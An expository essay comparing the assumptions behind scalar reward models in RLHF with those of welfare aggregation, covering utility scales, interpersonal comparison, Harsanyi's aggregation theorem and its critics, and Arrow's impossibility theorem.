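# Scalar reward and comparable utility as shared assumptions of reward modeling and welfare aggregation

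## What scalar rewards and welfare sums assume

Developers of AI assistants commonly train them with a reward model, a learned function that takes a piece of text and returns one real number, higher for text that people tend to prefer. In an older practice of the same kind, welfare economists assign a number to how well each person fares under a policy and add the numbers up. AI alignment draws on both practices. It studies how to make AI systems act on the preferences or values of the people they serve, who are called principals. A one-principal model describes an AI that serves one person, and a many-principal model describes an AI that serves several, who may want incompatible things. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) connects both kinds of model to the principal–agent problem in economics.

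If a one-principal model and a many-principal model both lead to the conclusion that an AI ought to ask before it acts, we may have learned something about values. Philosophers of science call agreement among models with different assumptions robustness, and it is usually some evidence that a result does not depend on any one of those assumptions. But both models represent values as real numbers, so the shared conclusion might come from the arithmetic of real numbers rather than from what people care about. To find out which, we need to know what the numbers assume, and a reward for one person assumes less than a sum over many.

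### Orderings and numbers

One person's preferences over a set of options can be written as a relation R, where x R y means "x is at least as good as y". Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give the standard conditions on R. It is transitive if x R y and y R z imply x R z. It is complete if, for any two distinct options, x R y or y R x (both hold when the options are equally good). A relation that meets both conditions, and for which x R x always holds, is a preference ordering.

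Completeness means that for any two options, however different, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. This rules out incommensurable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good. A person might describe two careers she could have had this way.

A utility function gives every option a number so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x R y. Many functions can represent the same preferences. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and −7. Applying any strictly increasing function to the numbers keeps their order. Economists call utility ordinal when that order is the only information the numbers carry. With ordinal utility, the 100 doesn't show that the person loves tea.

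With cardinal utility, the sizes of the differences between numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. The only permitted changes are therefore positive affine transformations, which multiply every number by a positive constant a and add a constant b. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. It changes the zero and the unit but preserves the ratio of one difference to another, because subtracting cancels b and dividing cancels a.

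The usual way to obtain such numbers is through lotteries, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If tea has utility 1 and water has utility 0, the utility of coffee is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble that yields tea with probability p and water otherwise. If her preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness is one of them), she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility, and only positive affine changes to the utilities preserve that property. The theorem does not establish that the numbers also measure how strongly she feels about tea.

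### Comparing one person with another

Adding a second person makes two new kinds of statement possible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes. A level comparison is a claim that one person is at least as well off under x as another is under y. A unit comparison relates one person's gain or loss to another's, such as the claim that Ana gains twice as much from a switch as Ben loses.

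Whether such statements mean anything depends on what the numbers are taken to measure. In 1970, Amartya Sen made each view precise by specifying which changes to everyone's numbers leave the information the same. A comparison is meaningful if none of these changes affects whether it is true, and a rule that ranks options for the group must give the same ranking after any of them. Which comparisons and rules pass depends largely on whether each person's numbers may change separately or everyone's must change together.

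| What the numbers carry | Changes that lose no information | Comparisons that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparability | Any increasing function, a separate one for each person | Better and worse for each person alone |
| Cardinal utility, no comparability | Multiply by a positive a and add b, with separate a and b for each person | Also the relative size of one person's own gains and losses |
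| Ordinal utility, level comparability | Any increasing function, the same one for everybody | Who is better off than whom |
| Cardinal utility, unit comparability | Multiply by the same positive a for everybody, add a separate b for each | Gains and losses across people |
| Cardinal utility, full comparability | The same a and the same b for everybody | Levels across people, and gains and losses |

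A two-person case shows why a sum needs the common multiplier. Ana's utilities for options x and y are 1 and 0, and Ben's are 0 and 0.6. The total is 1 for x and 0.6 for y, so x ranks higher. Now suppose Ben's numbers are doubled to 0 and 1.2. The total for y rises to 1.2, so y ranks higher. Ben still ranks x, y and every lottery between them as he did before, because doubling is a positive affine change that multiplies all his expected utilities by the same factor. Multiplying Ben's numbers alone by anything above 5/3 would also put y first. Doubling both people's numbers would keep x first, with totals of 2 and 1.2.

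Adding a constant to Ben's numbers, by contrast, doesn't change which option has the higher total. If he gets an extra 10 under both options, the totals become 11 and 10.6, and the gap between them stays the same. Ranking options by their sum therefore doesn't require a common zero or a judgment about whether Ana is better off than Ben.

Some other rules do depend on who is better off than whom. Maximin, a rule close to John Rawls's difference principle, ranks options by the utility of whoever is worst off. If both of Ben's original numbers are raised by 0.5, maximin picks x, because the worse-off person has 0.5 under x and 0 under y. If they are lowered by 0.5, it picks y, because the worse-off person has 0 under y and −0.5 under x. The sum is larger for x in both cases. Level comparability is therefore different from unit comparability and cannot replace it. Suppose Ana's utilities were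 4 and 1 and Ben's were 0 and 2, so that x wins by 4 to 3. Taking the square root of all four numbers preserves every fact about who is better off than whom, but y now wins by about 2.41 to 2.

Lotteries make Ana's and Ben's utilities cardinal, but without comparability between people, this adds nothing to their individual rankings when the group ranks two options. Blackorby and Bossert give a short proof. If a person's utilities for the two options are u and v, with u ≠ v, and Φ is any increasing function, then the straight line through (u, Φ(u)) and (v, Φ(v)) slopes upward. A positive affine change can therefore produce the same two numbers as Φ. So if the group's ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities for those two, a rule that is insensitive to separate positive affine changes in each person's utilities is also insensitive to separate increasing changes. For example,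 a positive affine change can turn Ben's 0 and 0.6 into 0 and any positive number.

Which facts could settle Ben's multiplier depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, comparisons between people are hard to justify, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because each person feels only their own. If it is the satisfaction of desires, one might assign everyone the same welfare level at their most preferred option and the same lower level at their least preferred. That makes the comparison empirical but produces some odd results: someone content with cheap food counts as no better off eating it than someone satisfied only by caviar is when eating caviar. Comparisons are easier if welfare consists in resources or in what a person is able to do, though these may not correspond closely to what she prefers.

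### What each construction needs

The main method that puts scalar rewards to work on language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a basic pipeline of three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. They collect people's judgments about which of two or more outputs is better, and fit a reward model to those judgments. Then they let the language model generate outputs, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula

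P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where r is the reward, P(x over y) is the probability that a judge picks x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95. Fitting the model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero is arbitrary, while the unit depends on how consistently people choose. RLHF is by now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training, next to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

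The counterpart in welfare economics is the social welfare function, a rule that takes the utilities or rankings of all individuals and returns one ranking for the group. The utilitarian version ranks x at least as high as y when the sum of everyone's utilities for x is at least the sum for y. Maximin is another version. Which rules can be used depends on the conditions one imposes and on what information one has about how welfare compares between individuals. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) stresses the role of this information for systems that control many agents.

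A scalar reward assumes completeness and cardinality even when it represents only one person's preferences. It assumes completeness because, of two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a single score cannot record that two answers are incommensurable. It assumes cardinality because a language model produces its outputs at random and reinforcement learning raises their average reward, which depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose three answers have rewards 3, 2 and 0. A system that always gives the middle answer averages 2, and one that chooses between the best and the worst by coin toss averages 1.5. If the middle reward falls to 1, the order stays the same, but the second system now has the higher average. A developer who used the scores only to pick the best answer from a batch would need only ordinal scores.

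A sum over people also requires completeness and cardinality of each person's utilities, and it adds a requirement of unit comparability, though not level comparability. Lambert and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in their list of assumptions behind RLHF. One assumption is that all preferences and goals can be "quantified and measured". Another is that a single model can represent many users by "aggregating and comparing individual utilities". They also credit the idea that utilities are comparable between people with inspiring the work on AI systems that serve one principal. That may be right historically, but a one-principal model does not logically need the idea. If such a model agrees with a many-principal model that adds utilities, unit comparability cannot be the common source of the agreement, though completeness and cardinality could be.

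In practice, developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled judgments of many paid workers, not to those of one person. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such a model leads to a system that optimises an implicit aggregation rule. The model looks like one person's reward function, but it weights people against each other, using weights that no one has stated.

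### Four positions

Economists, philosophers and alignment researchers disagree about whether these assumptions are sound, and their positions fall roughly into four groups. The first would add utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes the population's average utility the target of alignment and justifies this with John Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum from conditions on choice under risk. The second would use only rankings, following Kenneth Arrow, who held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and whose impossibility theorem shows how little rankings alone allow. The third would construct a common unit of utility. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) proposes doing so by finding a good, physical or abstract, for which an additional amount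 raises everyone's utility by the same number. The fourth denies that all values fit on one scale, so that for some pairs of options, any two numbers misdescribe how the options compare.

Adding, ranking and unit-building are rival ways to combine different people's preferences, but in their standard forms they all assume that each person's preference ordering is complete. Caradonna and Raines include completeness in their definition of a preference. Someone who believes that some options are incommensurable would reject this assumption even for a single person, so the objection also applies to a reward model fitted to Ana's judgments alone.

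## The case for adding utilities

The usual argument for adding utilities has two steps. The first is that one number per outcome can describe anyone whose aims are coherent. The second is that if a group is coherent in the same way and never overrides its members when they all agree, it must rank options by a weighted sum of those numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern developed the mathematics for the first step in the 1940s, and the economist John Harsanyi did so for the second in 1955.

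### Four axioms for one person

The axioms are conditions on preferences over lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the axioms like this:

- Completeness and transitivity: these mean what they meant for ordinary options, but now they apply to lotteries.
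- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some p makes the person indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

The argument depends most on the independence axiom, which early readers of the theory distrusted. Bowling and colleagues defend it with an example. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and someone offers you a choice of two coins with the same weighting. With either coin, you get chocolate on tails. On heads, you get an apple with one coin and a banana with the other. If the coin lands tails, your choice made no difference, and if it lands heads, you were in effect choosing between an apple and a banana. So you should take the apple coin, however the coins are weighted.

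Given the axioms, any lottery reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Take tea, coffee and water again, with utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, and offer someone a lottery with equal chances of coffee and water. By independence, we can replace the coffee with the gamble she finds equally good, a 70 per cent chance of tea and otherwise water. This leaves a 35 per cent chance of tea and a 65 per cent chance of water. She therefore prefers the lottery to a 30 per cent chance of tea and likes it less than a 40 per cent chance. For any lottery over these drinks, the chance of tea after the reduction is the lottery's expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function satisfies all four axioms.

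Differences between a person's utilities now correspond to choices she might make. According to Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), a move from A to A′ raises her utility by more than a move from B to B′ exactly when she prefers an even gamble between A′ and B to an even gamble between B′ and A. An economist who distrusts talk of "how much" someone wants a thing can at least accept this version of it.

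### From utilities to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs more than a utility for each outcome, because it trains a system to maximise the total of the rewards it receives at each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed the bolder "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Only Sutton's hypothesis bears on whether a single number can represent what a person wants, because it is about what goals are.

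Bowling and colleagues worked out when Sutton's hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose prizes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If the relation satisfies the four axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward requires remembering the entire history. Practitioners generally want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to get one.

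They call it temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the preference for "t then A" over "t then B" to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. (The lottery translation above gives "times as strong" its meaning, so the axiom mentions only preferences.) A preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

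u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

for every step t and history h. The rewards are unique up to a positive multiplier.

Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Someone who wants a different drink in the afternoon from the one she had in the morning prefers coffee after tea and tea after coffee. Under the axiom, a shared first step may shrink the gap between two futures but can't reverse which one is preferred, so no Markov reward expresses her goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed this way and gave efficient algorithms for detecting them. The usual fix is to add information to the description of the present, in this case a record of the morning's drink, so that a Markov reward can express the goal.

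Goals with a hard limit cause deeper trouble because they violate independence itself. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can break the axioms, and discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, speed and energy use. In a simple version, the taxi should go as fast as possible provided that its expected safety margin is not negative. Route A has speed 1 and margin 0. Route B has speed 3 and margin −1, so it is forbidden and A is better. If each is mixed half and half with a slow route C, which has speed 0 and margin 1, the mixture with A has speed 0.5 and margin 0.5, and the mixture with B has speed 1.5 and margin 0. Both mixtures are allowed and the one with B is faster, which reverses the preference for A over B.

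A defender of the axioms will struggle to take this goal seriously, because it makes the acceptability of route B depend on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. An engineer might answer that the regulator checks average risk. They disagree about which goals are reasonable, and the theorem is useful mainly because it helps locate that disagreement precisely.

Psychologists have extensively documented that people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal differs from pursuing it, and that their result concerns goals a person can state rationally. That seems right, but it does little to help a developer who has only people's choices to fit a reward model to. Completeness is also a problem because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, a reward function can encode only goals that allow no incomparable or incommensurable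 options.

All of this concerns a single person's preferences. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where a designer holds the preferences and a separate system does the learning, as in a one-principal model. The designer's preferences need to satisfy only the same kind of conditions as in the original theorem.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) begins by admitting that the old view of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable and comparable utilities had not survived criticism from the followers of Vilfredo Pareto. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing this sum with any function of economic and social variables that suits one's ethical judgments, a choice that Harsanyi's theorem greatly narrows.

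It has three premises. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The social preferences, those of the group or of whoever decides on its behalf, satisfy them too. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social preferences are indifferent as well. The conclusion is that the social utility U has the form

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

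where uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and the a's and b are constants.

The proof starts by describing each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives to persons 1 to n. If two lotteries have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so by the third premise U gives them the same value. U therefore depends only on the list. Each person satisfies the axioms, so her expected utility for a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries is halfway between her utilities for the two. The social utility of the mixture is halfway between its two values for the same reason, and the corresponding result holds for every other proportion. U therefore gives a mixture of two lists the same mixture of their values, which means it must be a linear function of the list plus a constant.

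Pareto indifference alone doesn't fix the signs of the weights, so a person's utility could count negatively. A stronger Pareto principle rules this out. If everyone finds A at least as good as B, the group must too, and if someone also strictly prefers A, so must the group. The philosopher Hilary Greaves states the theorem with this principle in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), and we can then choose every weight to be positive.

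*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, argues for building an AI on this result. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.) The post replaces the indifference premise with one that is harder to reject, that the AI prefers A to B if every person does. It also assumes that there are two options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Harsanyi's premise then follows. If everybody is indifferent between A and B, adding a tiny chance of C to A and the same chance of D to B makes everybody prefer the modified A. The AI must then prefer it too, however small the chance, so by continuity it cannot prefer the original B to the original A. Swapping C and D shows that it cannot prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent.

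For supporters, the main argument is that if an AI has coherent preferences but does not maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, it will, in some possible choice, take an option that everyone it serves likes less than an available alternative. One commenter on the post pointed out that a reader who dislikes this conclusion can still ask which premise to give up, and most of the literature since 1955 has asked that question.

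The weights are a separate problem. Ana again has utilities 1 and 0 for options x and y, and Ben has 0 and 0.6. If the social preferences rank x and y equally, the weights must satisfy a(Ana) × 1 = a(Ben) × 0.6, so we can take 0.6 for Ana and 1 for Ben. If we double all Ben's utilities, his weight drops to 0.5 and the social ranking doesn't change. The same doubling reversed the ranking under a plain sum, but here the social ranking is given and the weights are chosen to reproduce it.

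The theorem therefore gives no reason to weight people equally. A planner who counts Ana a thousand times as heavily as Ben, whatever scales we use for their utilities, satisfies every premise, including the stronger Pareto principle. We can always rescale each person's utilities so that all the weights equal 1 and the formula looks like an unweighted sum, but the unequal treatment is then built into the choice of scales. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts the criticism that he established at most weighted utilitarianism. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from his theorem and add axioms that determine the weights, which leads them to normalise each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

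### The impartial observer

Harsanyi tried to supply the equal weights in a second argument, first sketched in 1953. In it, an observer must rank policies without knowing which member of society he will turn out to be. He has an equal chance, 1/n, of being each member. If he ends up as Ana, he gets her circumstances and her tastes. Harsanyi held that this observer takes the moral point of view, since he has no one to favour.

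For the observer, every policy is a lottery over lives. Let v(x, i) be the value he places on living as person i under policy x. If he satisfies the axioms, he ranks policies by the average of v(x, 1) to v(x, n). When he imagines being Ana, he adopts her preferences, so v(x, Ana) must rank lotteries as she does. It can therefore differ from her utility function only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. The multipliers affect his ranking of policies, but the constants don't. He sets the multipliers through his preferences between lives, such as whether he would rather be Ana under x or Ben under y.

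The equal chances give people equal weights, and the observer's preferences between lives provide the comparisons between people. Harsanyi bases those preferences on what he calls an extended utility function. People differ in their tastes because they differ in genes, education and experience. If Rᵢ lists all those causes for person i, and Aᵢ lists her resources, then her utility is V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ). The function V is the same for everybody because it expresses the laws of human psychology. We know V only roughly, and we go wrong most often with people whose background is far from ours, but Harsanyi insists that even mistaken judgments of this kind are meaningful.

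Common sense supports him up to a point. If you can't use your ticket to a Mozart concert, you think about which friend would enjoy it most, and you usually reach an answer. He concedes that we may be unable to make some comparisons, such as how much pleasure admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art get from it, but he thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases.

Harsanyi also argues that if each person has cardinal utility, and we can sometimes tell when two people are equally well off, then we can compare their gains. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally well off in one pair of positions, and equally well off again in a better pair. Ana's gain from her first position to her second must then equal Ben's. Cardinal utility lets us measure each person's other gains against that one, so we can compare any gain of Ana's with any gain of Ben's, which is all we need to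 add their utilities.

The weak point in the argument is V. Even if psychological laws could predict how Ana would choose in every possible lottery, they would not determine her unit of utility, just as observing all those choices directly does not. The laws would have to connect her circumstances with something more than her preferences, such as how intensely she feels. Harsanyi may be right that such laws exist, but this is a psychological conjecture that the axioms don't support. John Rawls accepted the device of choosing in ignorance but denied that the chooser should maximise expected utility. He thought that such a chooser would protect the worst-off position.

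### Lottery utility and welfare

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even if we settle the weights. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well each person's life goes. Harsanyi adds up numbers that represent people's choices between lotteries, and his theorem doesn't show that these numbers measure welfare. Greaves describes Sen and Weymark's side as the dominant one in the literature.

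Lottery utility and welfare could easily differ. Suppose that welfare has a scale of its own, and that everybody's lottery utility is the square root of their welfare. They are then so cautious that they would swap an even gamble between welfare 0 and welfare 100 for a sure 25. Ana's welfare is 0 and Ben's is 4. One policy raises Ana to 1, and another raises Ben to 8. Ben's gain in welfare is four times Ana's, so the sum of welfare is higher under the policy that helps Ben. But Ana's lottery utility would rise by 1 and Ben's by only about 0.83, so an equally weighted sum of lottery utilities is higher under the policy that helps Ana. Every premise of the theorem can hold here, yet the resulting sum counts the same gain in welfare for more when the recipient is worse off. Utilitarians have traditionally rejected that weighting.

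Sen put the point mildly, writing that there is "no obligation to talk about V-values only", where V-values are von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers. Harsanyi retorted that Sen was recommending that people follow the utilitarian formula while refusing to use its name, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves remarks that this reply doesn't engage with what Sen said, and she asks whether Sen's point has any substance.

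Utilitarians need to know how much better one thing is than another. The philosopher and economist John Broome had already doubted that we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative in this way. If we don't, we can't compare the lottery scale with the true scale of welfare and find that they disagree.

Greaves develops this into a full defence of Harsanyi with an example about packages. Someone asks whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer, because ordinary talk about size doesn't settle whether "twice as big" means twice the side, face area or volume. We can say which of two cubes is bigger, but there is no fact about how much bigger it is. Greaves suggests that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before the 1940s, was indeterminate in the same way. If so, Harsanyi made no mistake. He gave a loose word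 one precise meaning, as a physicist might decide to use "mass" to mean rest mass, and proved something about well-being in that sense. Greaves holds the claim about indeterminacy tentatively, but she is more confident that the dispute is about the meaning of a word and not about a quantity that Harsanyi overlooked.

Sen and Weymark would have a stronger case if they could point to another scale. Greaves knows of three attempts to find one. If happiness is all that matters and comes in discrete steps, one could count the steps. If happiness depends on some physical magnitude in the brain, such as the firing rate of a type of neuron, one could measure that. Or one might split a life into dimensions such as health and education and add up a score for each, but this works only if the value of each dimension doesn't depend on the others, and it plainly does. Some who favor adding utilities would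 welcome the first attempt. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness to defend comparisons between people, an approach that doesn't require lotteries.

Greaves's defence clears Harsanyi of a confusion, but I think it gives no reason to prefer his scale to others. If the word leaves the scale open, then using the square of Ana's lottery utility, or its logarithm, also makes the word precise, and the choice between these scales decides whether Ana or Ben gets help. A supporter can still say that lottery utility is the only candidate we know how to measure, which is a decent practical reason for using it.

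### Equality and fair chances

Many people feel that adding utilities neglects equality. There are two ways to act on that feeling, and each gives up a different premise of the theorem.

Suppose we add a term for equality to the social utility, so that the AI's utility for an outcome is the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities minus the gap between them. The AI can either toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0, or give each of them 0.4 for certain. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them. The AI scores the toss at 1 − 1 = 0 and the certain option at 0.8, so it picks the certain option, even though both prefer the toss. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of case to argue against adding such a term. According to the post, equality matters only because people are averse to risk, and their utilities already reflect that.

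An egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself has a principled reason to reject a Pareto principle based only on people's prospects before the toss, because one of the two will certainly end up much worse off than the other. The central question is whether good prospects for everyone can justify an outcome that we know will be unequal.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to a different premise, that social preferences satisfy independence. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally ill and there is one dose of medicine. Giving it to Ana is as good, socially, as giving it to Ben. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is as good as handing it to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a fair chance. A weighted sum of utilities can't rank the toss above both outcomes, because the toss's value is the average of theirs, and an average can't exceed both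 values.

The standard reply, which Broome developed at length, is that Diamond described the outcomes incompletely. "Ana gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "Ana gets the medicine because an official chose her" are different outcomes, because Ben is treated unfairly in the second. Once we list them separately, preferring the toss breaks no axiom. But if we may split outcomes whenever a preference looks incoherent, independence no longer rules out any preference, so we need some limit on splitting. The Pareto premise also means that the unfairness can count socially only if it affects somebody's own utility.

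A commenter on the forum post raised a similar problem. One agent gets utility 1 if most of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if most of it becomes staples, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning if they fight. An AI that leaves neither worse off than fighting would have to prefer a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to getting either one for certain, and no coherent AI can. Another commenter proposed that the agents toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner. Each agent then has an expected utility of 0.5, and the AI is coherent. The first commenter was unsatisfied because the AI would reflect the result of the toss rather than what the agents jointly wanted. The proposal still avoids the fight, and it shows that fairness can come from the procedure for choosing an AI's goal.

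### When unanimity only nearly holds

Real decision makers don't respect unanimity in every comparison, so the aggregation theorem would be of little use if its conclusion failed at the first exception. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the conclusion still holds approximately. He weakens the Pareto principle by a margin ε. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, the decision maker may still prefer y, but by no more than ε. Some weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, is then within ε/2 of the decision maker's utility for every option.

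Suppose the decision maker's utilities run from 0 to 100 and ε is 4. Then some weighted sum is always within 2 points of the decision maker's utility. The bound is half of ε because the difference between the two varies by at most 4 from its lowest value to its highest, and adding a suitable constant centres that range on zero.

Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto premise. Everybody in his main setting, including the decision maker, still satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly, so the result doesn't address the evidence that people violate them. The margin is in the decision maker's own units, and if it is as large as the whole range of the decision maker's utilities, the approximating sum may give everyone a weight of zero. The individual weights are as arbitrary as before, because rescaling a person's utilities still rescales her weight.

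Disagreement about facts is a bigger problem for Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben support opposing teams, each is sure their own team will win a match, and both want to bet their shared budget on it. They agree only because at least one of them is wrong. Peitler and Schlag recount Philippe Mongin's finding that when people's probabilities differ as well as their tastes, social preferences generally can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility under a single set of probabilities. A commenter on the forum post suggested that an AI could use its own, better probabilities and ask what people would want if they shared them. This restores the theorem, but we would have to accept the AI overruling people who all agree.

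### The theorem in alignment research

Alignment researchers mostly cite Harsanyi to justify a target. Aouad and colleagues, for example, cite him to justify maximising average utility, and note that the additive form has been predominant in welfare economics since his result. They state his theorem with the added premise that social preferences treat users symmetrically, and conclude that the only compatible social utility is the unweighted sum, up to a change of zero and unit. For a fixed population, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the average.

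Symmetry is an attractive premise, but it does not by itself give people's utilities a common unit. It can mean that swapping Ana's and Ben's utility numbers makes no difference, which presupposes that the numbers are already in the same unit. It can also mean that swapping their preferences makes no difference, which does not by itself select a unit. Peitler and Schlag show that symmetry in this second sense, the axioms, and a strong Pareto principle cannot all hold if the ranking of the feasible options may depend neither on preferences about infeasible ones nor on which options are feasible. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, the common unit comes from assuming that the random noise in people's choices has the same spread for every user and measuring everyone's utility against it. The unweighted average depends on that assumption as much as on Harsanyi.

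Aouad and colleagues note in a footnote that their utilities are over sure outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. This difference is important because the reward model infers its utilities from choices between definite texts. Suppose it assigns Ana utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for three answers to a medical question. If these were utilities on a lottery scale, she would be indifferent between the middle answer and a gamble with a two-in-three chance of the best answer and a one-in-three chance of the worst. But she was never asked about gambles. If the worst answer is dangerous, she might want a 95 per cent chance of the best before she gave up the middle one, yet her choices between pairs of texts could be the same.

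Training then uses the numbers as if she had been asked, because it raises the expected utility of the language model's answers, which are a lottery over texts. It also penalizes the model for straying from the original. Aouad and colleagues point out that if the penalty vanishes and the model always gives its top-scoring answer, only the order of the average utilities matters. Even then, that order comes from averaging different people's numbers, which requires cardinal utilities in a common unit.

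## The case for using rankings only

Averaging people's utilities requires a common unit, and people's choices don't provide one. The ordinalists, a school of economists who became prominent in the 1930s, concluded that a group should decide using only its members' rankings.

Lionel Robbins gave the classic argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), writing that there is "no means of testing the magnitude of A's satisfaction as compared with B's". A blood test would not measure their satisfaction. B's choices wouldn't settle the comparison either, because they stay the same when we rescale B's utilities.

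Robbins accepted that people may sometimes compare one person's happiness with another's. In a 1938 note, he retold a story about an official in India who explained Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins sided with the official but could find no proof that would settle the disagreement, and concluded that counting people equally is an ethical postulate rather than a finding.

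Kenneth Arrow went further than Robbins in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He saw "no meaning relevant to welfare comparisons in the measurability of individual utility", which dismisses even the cardinal utilities derived from one person's preferences over lotteries. He argued that a ranking is enough to describe what someone chooses, and that different ways of fixing a unit rest on conflicting value judgments. This stronger claim needs a separate defence.

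### A majority cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose an AI assistant has to give one answer to three people who share a question. It can give a brief answer, a thorough one or a cautious one, and they rank these from best to worst as follows:

- Ana: brief, thorough, cautious
- Ben: thorough, cautious, brief
- Cleo: cautious, brief, thorough

Ana and Cleo prefer the brief answer to the thorough one, Ana and Ben prefer the thorough answer to the cautious one, and Ben and Cleo prefer the cautious answer to the brief one. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever answer the assistant gives, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

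Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could do better than majority voting. The rule has to turn everybody's rankings into one complete and transitive ranking for the group, and he imposed four conditions on it:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
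- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four when there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting satisfies the last three but doesn't produce a ranking in the cycle. The Borda count, which gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, always produces a ranking but violates independence. In the cycle, every answer gets 3 points. If Ben swaps cautious and brief, brief rises to 4 points and thorough stays at 3, although nobody has changed how they rank brief against thorough.

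The proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive sets. A set of people is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does, regardless of how others rank them. The Pareto condition makes the set of all people decisive. Arrow's conditions imply that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating this step leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

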